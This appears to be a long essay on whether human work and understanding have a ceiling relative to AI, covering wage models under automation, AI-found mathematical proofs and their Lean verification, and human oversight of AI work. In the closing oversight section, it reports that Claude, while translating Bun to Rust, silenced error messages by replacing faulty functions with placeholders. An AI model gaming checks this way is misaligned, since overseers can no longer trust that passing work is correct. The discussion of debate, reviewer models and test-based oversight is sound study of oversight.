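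When an AI system solves a problem that people haven't, it doesn't follow that people couldn't have solved it. Many open questions on Stack Exchange may be unanswered because no expert ever spent an afternoon on them. A famous problem that specialists have worked on for decades is better evidence of difficulty, but people sometimes solve those too. Fermat's last theorem, which says that no cube is the sum of two cubes and likewise for all higher powers, was open for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles proved it in 1994. In 1990 it would have been an obvious choice for a test of this kind, and a machine that proved it would have seemed to be doing something that people could not.

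Suppose mathematicians have a 2% chance of solving a problem in any given year. The problem then has an even chance of still being open after 34 years, and about one chance in eight after a century. A collection of old unsolved problems will therefore include some that people would eventually have solved, along with any that they never could. If an AI system solves one of these problems, we can't tell from its success which kind it was. We also can't test any longer whether people would have solved it on their own, because anyone who works on it afterwards can look up the answer.

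## What a ceiling does to wages in economic models

An employer choosing between hiring a person and buying a machine needs to know whether the machine can do the job and what it would cost, not the hardest problem people could ever solve. But machines keep improving, and if human tasks have a maximum complexity, there may eventually be no work left that only people can do.

Korinek's 2023 article illustrates the two possibilities with two charts showing how many work tasks there are at each level of complexity. One distribution is unbounded, with a curve that trails off to the right without end, and the other is bounded, with a curve that stops at a maximum. In both, machines take over the simplest tasks first and then more complex ones. At the time, Korinek gave a probability of more than 10% to each of three scenarios: an unbounded distribution, a bounded one in which machines reach the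 maximum in 20 years, and a bounded one in which they reach it in five.

### Korinek and Suh's model

Korinek and Suh model the whole economy with these two distributions. They divide work into "atomistic" tasks, which are far smaller than the duties in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, involves recalling a theory, producing speech, reading students' faces and keeping track of the lesson plan. Korinek and Suh assume that the atomistic tasks never change, even as jobs appear and disappear.

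The model ranks tasks by how much computing a machine needs to perform them. An "automation index" marks the most complex task that machines can do so far, and it grows by a fixed percentage each year, as computing power has. People can do every task, but machines can do only those below the index. On those tasks, one unit of capital (machines, computers and so on) does as much as one unit of labour.

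A single formula combines the tasks into total output:

Y = A × [average of y^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here Y is output, A is overall productivity, y is the amount of work that goes into a task, and σ measures how easily one task can replace another. Korinek and Suh assume that σ is below 1, so tasks depend on one another. Their simulations set σ to 0.5, which makes output equal to A times the harmonic mean of the amounts of work. Suppose half of the tasks get 10 units of work each and the other half get 1. The harmonic mean is 2/(1/10 + 1/1), or about 1.8. Doubling the plentiful work raises it only to 1.9, while doubling the scarce work raises it to 3.3. Whoever does the scarce tasks can therefore earn a great deal.

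The scarcity of labour depends on how many tasks are left to people. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. If machines do every task they can and people do the rest, each automated task gets K/Φ units of work and each remaining task gets L/(1 − Φ). These amounts are equal when Φ = K/(K + L).

Below that share, labour is scarce. An extra worker adds more to output than an extra unit of capital, so the wage is higher than the return on capital. Above it, there are more workers than are needed for the tasks only people can do, so some work on automated tasks alongside the machines. Labour and capital are then interchangeable, and a unit of either earns A. If there is as much capital as labour, labour stops being scarce when machines can do half of all tasks. If there is ten times as much capital, this happens when machines can do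 ten-elevenths of them, or 91%.

### Wages rise before they fall

Automation has two opposite effects on wages in this model. It lets plentiful capital do more of the tasks, which raises output and makes the remaining human work more valuable. But it also crowds the same number of people into fewer tasks. If the amount of capital is fixed, the first effect is stronger early on and the second later.

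Korinek and Suh give an example with ten times as much capital as labour and a σ of 0.2, which means tasks depend on one another very strongly. According to their formulas, the wage starts at A, peaks at about 6.8 times A when machines can do 82% of tasks, then drops by about 85%, returning to A by 91%. Almost one task in ten still needs a person at that point, so workers could suffer well before machines reach any ceiling.

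In reality people save and invest, which adds capital and makes labour scarcer again. If machines can do a share Φ of tasks and σ is 0.5, saving can raise the wage to at most A/(1 − Φ)². That limit is 100 times A when machines can do 90% of tasks, and 10,000 times A when they can do 99%. When machines can do every task, the wage is A however much people have saved, because nobody will pay a worker more than it costs to have a machine do the same work.

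If the distribution of tasks is bounded, the automation index reaches the maximum in finite time, and the wage must fall to A. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of full automation in 20 years, wages grow slightly at first but collapse before the 20 years are up, because automation outpaces saving. When full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. The economy then grows 18% a year, and almost all the extra income goes to owners of capital.

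### When the tasks never run out

For the unbounded case, Korinek and Suh use a Pareto distribution, in which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks at a constant rate each year but never reaches zero. Wages then depend on whether capital can grow fast enough to keep up with automation. Capital's long-run growth rate is (A − ρ − δ)/η. In their simulations A is 0.5, ρ (how much people discount the future) is 0.04, δ (how fast capital wears out) is 0.1, and η (how reluctant people are to let their consumption vary) is 2, which gives a growth rate of 0.18.

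If the yearly rate of task automation is above 0.18, automation outpaces saving and the wage falls to A, even though there are always tasks that only people can do. Between 0.09 and 0.18, wages grow forever at (0.18 − rate)/σ, so faster automation reduces wage growth. Faster automation increases wage growth when the rate is 0.09 or below, because wages then grow at rate/(1 − σ).

| Yearly rate of task automation | Time to automate half of the remaining tasks | Long-run wage growth per year |
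|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 years | 2% |
| 0.05 | 14 years | 10% |
| 0.09 | 8 years | 18% |
| 0.12 | 6 years | 12% |
| 0.15 | 5 years | 6% |
| 0.20 | 3 years | none (the wage falls to A) |

The first row is Korinek and Suh's "business as usual" scenario, which resembles the past century in rich countries. The thresholds are illustrative. An A of 0.5 means a machine pays for itself in two years, ignoring wear, which seems optimistic. If A were 0.3, the thresholds would be 0.08 and 0.04.

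An unbounded distribution therefore protects wages only if its tail of complex tasks is thick. Korinek and Suh report that the computing used to train leading AI systems has doubled about every six months, or quadrupled every year. With the automation index growing that fast, wages would avoid collapse only if each quadrupling automated less than about a sixth of the remaining tasks. In the National Bureau of Economic Research version of the paper, they instead write that wages may rise for ever if automation proceeds "sufficiently slowly". The two conditions are equivalent in the model, since a thick tail and slow progress both lower the yearly rate of task automation. For the same reason, a long period of rising wages would not show whether human tasks have a maximum complexity.

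A collapse in wages would not show that there is a ceiling. In another of Korinek and Suh's simulations, machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, but a long tail of tasks remains. Wages collapse, then start to grow again around the ninth year, once people have accumulated enough capital to make labour scarce. Wages can also collapse permanently without a ceiling if production needs something that nobody can make more of, such as minerals. When such resources account for 10% of output, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after 25. But if machines also automate research, productivity (A) can rise quickly, and wages can start growing again even after machines can do every task.

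### Is the model's maximum a limit on people?

Korinek and Suh's scale ranks tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, rather than by how hard people find them. The last task to need a person could therefore be one that almost everyone finds easy.

The argument for a maximum task complexity is based on the brain's finite capacity, but that capacity doesn't show how long people will take to write the software a machine would need to match a brain. A maximum that machines reach in 500 years would make little difference to anyone working today.

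A maximum for atomistic tasks also doesn't imply a ceiling on what people can do by combining them. Turing's clerk needs only a few simple operations, and a machine that can do those can do everything the clerk can. So even if Turing's argument shows that people with paper have no ceiling, competition from machines could still lower the clerk's wages.

Korinek and Suh apply similar reasoning to new jobs. Technology creates work as well as destroying it, as economists often point out, and there may be endless ways to combine a limited set of small tasks into new jobs. But if machines can do every small task, they can do the new jobs too. For example, someone from 1990 would not have recognised the job of prompt engineer, a person who writes instructions for AI systems, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which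 people did long before AI.

This argument is persuasive only if combining tasks is itself a task of limited complexity. Korinek and Suh count keeping track of a plan as one of the atomistic tasks in teaching. But if tracking a longer plan always takes more computing, and people can handle ever longer plans with notes and colleagues, there may be no most complex atomistic task. The disagreement over bounded and unbounded distributions may depend largely on whether the complexity of combining tasks is limited, which the finite capacity of one brain doesn't settle.

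Korinek and Suh also extend their model to workers who differ in the maximum complexity of the tasks they can do. Once the automation index passes a worker's maximum, that worker earns only A. The shrinking group who can still do more complex tasks earn more and more. Most people's wages then depend on the ceiling for an ordinary worker, which could be far below the ceiling for the most capable.

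Another simplification is that the automation index grows at the same rate whatever happens to wages. *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share*, a blog post by Nottingham, reports an objection from the economist Phil Trammell that if wages stay high, companies have a strong incentive to automate the work people still do. Labour's share of income might then fall even if tasks have no maximum complexity. In terms of the table, high wages could push the yearly rate of automation up towards the level at which wages stop growing.

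In Farboodi, Koh and Xia's *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the pace of automation depends on the economy in a different way. Machines learn each task from data that the economy generates by performing it, so workers help train the machines that replace them. If tasks depend on one another, as they do in Korinek and Suh's model, machines eventually do almost everything. Wages rise at first and then stagnate.

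Without growth in the amount of capital, the last part of this process is very slow, because labour's share of tasks shrinks as a power of time. If it shrank in inverse proportion to time, for example, it might be 10% after 10 years and would still be 1% after 100. At Korinek and Suh's rate of 0.09, going from 10% to 1% takes about 26 years. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, people keep the last tasks because they do them more cheaply than machines. The model doesn't require those tasks to be too complex for machines, or human ability to have a ceiling.

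### Why wages might not collapse

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that machines can do all valuable work, given enough computing, and that the amount of computing grows without limit, but concludes that people still earn positive wages. Computing is always scarce to some extent, so a worker who saves some of it is worth paying. If it would take $30 of computing to replace an hour of a nurse's work, the nurse can earn up to $30 an hour.

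Restrepo distinguishes two kinds of work. If the amount of "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy or food, stays fixed, either the economy stops growing or the price of that work rises without limit. "Supplementary" work, which might include hospitality, crafts and literature, can stay at the same level while everything else grows. He proves that machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it. Companies may leave some supplementary work entirely to people, but only because paying them costs less than the computing needed to replace them.

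Output then depends on the sum of computing and human work, with each person counted as the amount of computing that would replace them. Korinek and Suh's model has the same form once labour and capital are interchangeable, and output equals A(K + L). Labour's share of income is L/(K + L), which is 9% when there is ten times as much capital as labour and 0.1% when there is a thousand times as much. As capital grows relative to labour, this share approaches zero, even though no worker's pay has to fall.

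Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up earning less than they did before AI could do their work. Suppose 1% of them moved to a separate zone without AI and worked as people used to. Their output would be worth 1% of what the whole workforce used to earn. If the economy uses its resources efficiently, those workers must already add at least that much to output where they are, or moving them would raise the total. So total wages are at least as high as before.

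Restrepo's result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's collapse, because its formal version compares the new economy with one in which computers do no work at all. In the example with ten times as much capital as labour, the wage after the 85% drop from its peak is A, the same as it would be without automation. If today's wages already benefit from machines that can do only some tasks, they could fall a long way and still satisfy Restrepo's guarantee.

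The guarantee also covers only the total, so some workers could lose while others gain. And it can fail if people need land, energy or other limited resources, because the workers in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of such resources. He argues that even without that, wages and income from land together would not fall, though a worker who owns no land could still be worse off.

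How painful the change is depends on what holds automation back. If companies know how to automate a job but have to wait until computing is cheap enough, pay changes gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing is plentiful but companies are waiting for the right software, pay can drop suddenly when that software arrives. Until then, workers whose skills machines can't yet copy may earn far more than the cost of the computing that will replace them.

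### Comparative advantage

People often argue that there will always be work for humans because of comparative advantage, the principle that explains why a country can gain from trade even if it is worse at producing everything. Suppose a machine can write ten reports or cook two meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. The machine is better at both, but it could write five reports in the time it takes to cook a meal, while the person could write only one, so it makes sense for the person to cook.

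The argument shows that there is useful work for the person, but not that the work pays enough to live on. A machine can cook a meal in half an hour and the person takes an hour, so nobody will pay the person more for that hour than half an hour of the machine's time costs. If machines rent for $2 an hour, the person can earn at most $1 an hour by cooking.

Restrepo adds that the principle doesn't reserve any bottleneck work for people. If only people cooked while the number of machines kept growing, reports would multiply while the number of meals stayed fixed. Once meals became valuable enough, companies would use some machines to cook. The same happens in trade, where a very large country may produce both goods even if its small neighbour specialises in one. The large country's costs then set the price.

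### Work that people want humans to do

Some work may stay with people because customers prefer it that way. Computers have played chess better than any human for decades, but fans still follow human tournaments. Other work may stay with people for moral reasons. Someone might accept that a machine would reach fairer verdicts and still believe only a person should send another person to prison.

Korinek and Suh call jobs "nostalgic" if society keeps them for people even though machines could do them, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. In their model, even a modest amount of such work would keep wages high. Suppose 10% of all tasks stayed human forever and people kept investing until the yearly return on capital fell to 14%, where further saving stops being worthwhile under their parameters. By their formulas, the wage would settle at about 27 times A.

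That figure depends on every task being essential to all the others. The model implies that the work of priests would become enormously valuable if the economy produced a thousand times as much of everything else. Restrepo would probably classify much of this work as supplementary, in which case its pay could never exceed the cost of the computing that could replace it. Anyone who hopes that nostalgic jobs will support wages therefore has to explain why the rest of the economy couldn't grow without them.

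Preferences for human workers may also weaken as machines improve. Restrepo asks whether people would insist on a human therapist if they could have an AI system that knew them perfectly, never got tired and was as good as the best therapists in the world. A parent with a sick child would probably choose the better diagnosis even if it came from a machine. Moral objections might last longer, but only among people who would keep human judges even if they knew that machines would convict fewer innocent people. Korinek and Suh themselves expect that leaving such decisions to people may become hard to defend once machines are clearly fairer.

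Governments could also limit automation to support wages. Korinek and Suh simulate this for a scenario in which machines could otherwise do everything within 20 years. A planner who wants wages to grow as fast as possible changes almost nothing for the first 14 years, then slows automation. Wages keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing, but output is eventually only a tiny fraction of what it could have been.

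Verification and physical work might also keep their value. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that wages could rise as people who can verify AI systems' work become scarcer. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) argues that labour would keep a fixed share of income forever if some essential physical tasks were impossible to automate, but that this share would eventually fall to zero if they were only very expensive to automate. In Bara's example, which uses rough guesses, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of mental work. Machines take over the mental work after about 12 years and the physical work after about 92, and labour keeps half of all income between those dates.

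The permanent version of Bara's argument is hard to accept, since the human body does this work with a finite amount of energy and computation. But 80 years is longer than a career, so for anyone working today, a delay that long might have the same effect as a permanent limit.

### Models and data from 2026

A newer model runs only to 2030 and makes no assumption about a maximum complexity. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, divides workers into two groups. AI can do some of the work of the "cognitive" group, which includes managers, professionals, and sales and office staff, but it doesn't directly affect everyone else's work. The paper gives no probabilities for its three scenarios. The table compares each scenario in 2030 with an economy without AI, in which labour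 would receive 60% of income and unemployment would be 3.8%.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labour's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Total output | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
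| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Even in the extreme scenario, the average wage is higher than it would be without AI. This fits the rising part of Korinek and Suh's curve, since people still do most of the tasks they do now and the work that AI can't do becomes more valuable. But a large share of pay shifts from office workers to people such as builders and electricians. Higher unemployment cancels out most of the gain in the average wage, so total labour income is only 0.5% higher than without AI, and almost all of the extra output goes to the owners of capital.

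The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is one reason the researchers stop at 2030. If robots improved as fast as software, the gains in manual jobs might be much smaller or disappear.

Korinek and colleagues report that AI's measured effects on the labour market have been fairly muted so far, although its use has grown rapidly. The effects may stay small, or they may have barely begun. The paths in the three scenarios hardly differ until after 2027, so it is hard to tell the scenarios apart using present data.

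The public is also divided over what machines will be able to do. In the researchers' August 2026 survey of 10,980 American adults, 39% expected AI to be able to make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, while 40% thought it never would. When the researchers put the median answers to all their questions into the model, the results were close to the substantial scenario.

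## Machine results that people can verify but not yet understand

When a machine discovers something new, people still have to check whether it is right, and they may want to understand why. Producing a result, verifying it and understanding it are separate abilities, so a ceiling on one might not apply to the others.

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 isn't prime by giving two factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said finding them took him "three years of Sundays". Checking them by hand takes about a hundred small multiplications, which a schoolchild could do in an afternoon.

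Understanding a result is different from verifying it. Anyone can add 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 and get 16, which is 4 × 4, but this doesn't explain why the first few odd numbers always add up to a square. To see why, it helps to draw a square of dots and notice that each new odd number is exactly enough dots to add one more row and column.

### The four-colour theorem

Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries always differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this, the four-colour theorem, in 1976 with the help of a computer. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries. Appel and Haken showed that this map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 patterns. They used the computer to show, for each pattern, that if a map containing it needed five colours, some smaller map would too. This contradicts the choice of a map with the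 fewest countries, so no map needs five colours.

The computer ran for more than 1,000 hours to help prove the four-color theorem, and nobody could repeat its checks by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. Until then, a mathematician could survey a proof, reading it from beginning to end and seeing that each step was right. For this proof, they had to accept one step because a reliable computer had produced the result, much as a physicist relies on an instrument. The philosopher Paul Teller replied that surveying is only how people check proofs, and isn't part of what makes something a proof.

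The mathematician William Thurston later suggested that the controversy came from a wish to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts that it was. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the whole theorem, which was a much better check but did not help explain why the theorem was true.

### Trusting a proof without reading it

In a formal proof, every step follows from the axioms of mathematics, or from earlier steps, by a fixed rule of logic. A person could in theory check a proof by hand, but as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, computers generally do it because there are so many steps. Lean, a widely used system for checking proofs, sends every proof to a small program called the kernel, which accepts it only if every step passes. The check is the same no matter who wrote the proof or how.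 Even if an AI system wrote a million-step proof by guesswork, a correct kernel would reject it if there were a gap in the last step.

Someone who relies on the kernel can skip the proof but still has to read the statement it is supposed to prove. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's last theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a statement, although nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a faulty definition implied that there were no finite simple groups, for example, a proof of their classification would be valid but worthless.

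Reading the statement can take a lot of work when it depends on many definitions. The formal statement of the classification relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those of the exceptional groups. He thinks the strongest evidence that they are right is that the proof worked, presumably because a mistake would probably have made the theorem false. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of the papers with code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily have assumed so.

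People also have to trust the checker. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof only because of a bug in its kernel, as Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), describes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. A week-old version of an independent checker also accepted it, because of a different bug. Lean's developers published a fix for the kernel bug an hour after receiving a report.

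The developers have since added a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could still contain a bug. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) addresses this with a second version in another programming language, since the same bug is very unlikely to affect both.

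### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates that there are about 78,628 primes below a million, which is about 130 more than the true number, 78,498. The hypothesis implies that for any number x above 2,657, the error is less than √x × ln(x)/(8π), or about 550 when x is a million. Strictly, the hypothesis is about where a certain function equals zero. People had already confirmed it for the first 12 trillion of these zeros, and Pagel (2026) notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that almost nobody thought it was false.

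On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The release consisted of a four-page note and a Lean archive of about 17 million lines, but no paper explained the argument. Alpöge said a written version would be more than 250,000 pages long, but later called this a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real figure as about 60,000.

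Reading the archive at one line a second would take about 197 days without sleep, and nobody could follow it at that speed. At one line a minute, it would take about 140 years of full-time work, so no single person could check the original version by reading it.

Verifying it with computers took about a day. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its main library certified four things:

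- The statement is correct. It was already in the library, where experts had checked it carefully.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people had tried it.
- The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Lean's kernel, con-leche and several other checkers all accepted it.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports another check, which found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The check lists every axiom the proof depends on, so an extra assumption would have appeared there.

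A human proof released on the same day shows that a proof can be readable without being easy to verify. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. One specialist had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people using AI models had reported problems.

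The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that Alpöge's proof is correct. The same is true of most long proofs that people have written. The human proof of the classification had faults that went unnoticed for decades. A mistake in the Riemann proof seems much less likely to go unnoticed, because it would have to get past several separately written checkers.

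### How much people can explain so far

Mathematicians know much less about why the proof works. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them, and put this one last. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Even Alpöge isn't an expert in all the mathematics involved, and he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

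The most detailed attempt at an explanation that Rubinstein links to is his own 265-page draft, written with the help of AI models. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to 13 claims in the language of classical number theory, none of which it proves outright. So the draft outlines the argument, but readers still have to rely on the Lean code for the hardest parts.

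Such an account also needs checking against the code. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which showed that the Lean proof accompanying an earlier OpenAI result about fluid flow doesn't match the written proof. A readable explanation could likewise be plausible but differ from the argument the kernel accepted.

The proof has already become much shorter. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable edition of about 300,000. Reading nonstop at one line a second, a person would need 21 hours for the shorter version and three and a half days for the longer one. At one line a minute, the readable edition would take about two and a half years of full-time work, which is long but possible for one person. In five days, reading the proof went from above one person's ceiling to below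 it, although nobody's abilities had changed.

Someone who read every line might still, like Turing's clerk, be able to confirm each step without seeing where the steps lead. Mathematicians want to find the main ideas and reuse them. Pagel expects the code to contain new links between branches of mathematics, but nobody knows where they are. According to Torres's summary of his reaction, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that extracting the ideas will take years.

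It is too early to tell whether any ideas in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis are beyond human understanding, because the proof is only about two weeks old. Mathematicians are trying to understand it. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about it. They have some reason for optimism. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that an AI system proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker claim about the same function, earlier in 2026, and that human experts had unpacked that proof by October.

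### Does a proof have to give understanding?

Some philosophers think that a proof nobody understands isn't what mathematicians mean by a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that proofs have a special status because they give people reasons to believe a result without taking anyone's word for it, since a reader can in principle check the whole argument alone. For that, they say, a proof has to be intelligible, and mathematicians have to be able to share its ideas with one another. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) similarly argue that neither a proof's formal correctness nor its value to mathematicians guarantees the other.

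The opposite view is that a checked proof is a proof whether or not anyone understands it. The Lean and Mathlib communities call Alpöge's archive a proof without qualification. Hales values mathematics above all for its consistency and reliability, so he would presumably give more weight to the check than to the explanation.

De Toffoli and Duede's argument about taking someone's word seems the weaker part of their case. They accept that in practice mathematicians have to trust one another outside their own fields, and people relied on the classification of finite simple groups although apparently nobody had read it all. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can check the Riemann proof, which arguably requires less trust in other people. A better reason to treat the Riemann proof differently is that each part of the classification had at least one author who understood it and could answer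 questions. The Association for Human Mathematics complains that nobody can reasonably claim to understand the Riemann proof or to be responsible for it.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "proof". The essay *On the current debate about AI replacing Mathematicians* points out that a proof can both convince people that a claim is true and help them understand why. Which matters depends on what someone wants to do. Pagel notes that mathematicians have spent a century proving results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". Those results now hold unconditionally, and nobody needs to understand the new proof to use them. But a mathematician has to understand the new proof's methods to adapt them to another problem.

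The choice may also affect who receives the million dollars that the Clay Mathematics Institute offers for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement historic, but said the principles behind the institute's rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

### A counterexample that is quick to check

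Some machine discoveries are much easier to verify. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about rules that turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. One such rule turns (x, y) into (x, y + x²). Its Jacobian, which measures how much the rule stretches space near each point, is 1 everywhere. Subtracting the square of the first number from the second undoes the rule. According to the conjecture, whenever the Jacobian is the same non-zero number everywhere, another rule of this kind undoes the first.

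One rule is enough to refute this if it has a constant Jacobian but turns two different lists into the same list, because nobody could then tell which list it started from. In July 2026, Alpöge announced a three-dimensional counterexample he had found with Claude. A person can check it by multiplying out the Jacobian and applying the rule to the two lists. Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that the result had already been checked in Lean by the time he woke up.

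In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, published the same month, Tao noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. Verifying it doesn't show how anyone could have thought of it, so it still needed explaining. But a mathematician has far less to work through when explaining a single formula than when starting with 17 million lines. Alpöge and Claude found both results, so the difference between the two cases seems to come from how much there is to understand.

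### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess offers a more direct test of whether people can learn ideas they didn't find for themselves. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became far stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract some of what the program had learned and teach it to four grandmasters.

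The researchers looked for concepts in the patterns of activity inside AlphaZero's network by comparing positions that followed from its chosen moves with positions that followed from worse ones. They kept a concept only if it seemed to be missing from human games and if a weaker version of the program could learn it from examples. They then made puzzles from positions in which each concept was important.

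In the experiment, the grandmasters first solved puzzles on their own, then saw AlphaZero's moves for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts in words. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

All four improved, with scores rising from 0% to 42%, 25% to 42%, 33% to 58% and 38% to 44%. The average rose from 24% to 46%. This suggests that people can start to learn some of what a machine discovers from a few examples, even though they hadn't found it in centuries of play.

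The evidence is thin, though. Each player had only 12 or 16 puzzles per stage, so the smallest gain amounts to a single puzzle. The study had no comparison group, and some of the improvement may have come from players getting used to the kind of move AlphaZero tends to play. Choosing the right move more often also doesn't prove that the players understood why it was right.

The result is also limited as evidence about a ceiling because the researchers dropped any concept that the weaker program couldn't learn from examples. The dropped concepts may well have included the hardest ones. If people can never understand some of AlphaZero's ideas, as McGinn believes they can never understand the explanation of consciousness, the grandmasters may never have seen those ideas.

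## How people can oversee AI work they could not do themselves

People who oversee AI systems need to judge work correctly even when they couldn't have done it themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) distinguishes three levels of difficulty. People can show a machine how to do some tasks. They can't demonstrate others, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot, but can still tell a good attempt from a bad one. In the hardest cases, they can't judge an answer reliably because it may have a flaw too subtle for them to notice.

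In mathematics, a small program can check every step of a formal proof, so people don't have to find the flaws themselves. Most work has no such checker, and people who can't find its flaws need some other help.

### More code than anyone can read

Even easy judgments become impossible when there are too many. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Anthropic's model Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. The old version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once for 11 days while Sumner supervised, and the final change added 1,009,272 lines.

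Kemerer and Paulk's *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (2009) found that people who reviewed code at 200 lines an hour or less caught more than half of its defects. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 5,050 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work, to review Sumner's change. *Effective Technical Reviews* (2024) gives 100 to 125 lines an hour for formal reviews, at which the review would take four to five years. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* advises staying below 500 lines an hour, at which it would still take at least a year.

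About 57 reviewers could have read the whole change in 11 eight-hour days. At its fastest, though, Claude wrote 1,300 lines a minute, and keeping up with that would have taken 390 reviewers.

Sumner relied mainly on tests instead. Bun already had a test suite with over a million checks, written in a third language, so the same tests could run on both versions. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change, with instructions to assume the code was wrong. They didn't see the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. Sumner compared much of the old and new code himself, and rewrote the instructions when he saw a fault recurring, such as Claude getting rid of error messages by replacing the faulty functions with placeholders. Before accepting the change, he also made sure the tests were really running.

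The new version introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed, and removed 128 old ones. One of the 19 came from a line that looks nearly the same in both languages, but the new language leaves it out of the released version. As a result, the feature worked in developers' test builds and broke on release. A person comparing the two lines could easily have missed the difference too.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. The translation may still contain bugs that nobody has found. It was also unusually easy to test, because its behavior could be compared with the old program's. For a program written from scratch, somebody has to decide what counts as correct, and the tests cover only what their author thought of.

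*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human code review is no longer worth the time it takes. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on it, and AI reviewers leave fewer and fewer defects for them to find. This may well be right for ordinary defects, but someone still has to establish that the AI reviewers are reliable, which brings back the problem of how people can check work they could not do themselves. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the one that wrote the code may also miss the same defects.

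### Two debaters and a judge

Irving and colleagues propose training AI systems through debate, in which they find each other's flaws. Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements for or against the answers. A person then decides which system said the most true and useful things. Only one system can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. If the training works, the systems learn that false answers lose, and people can afterwards use their answers without holding a debate.

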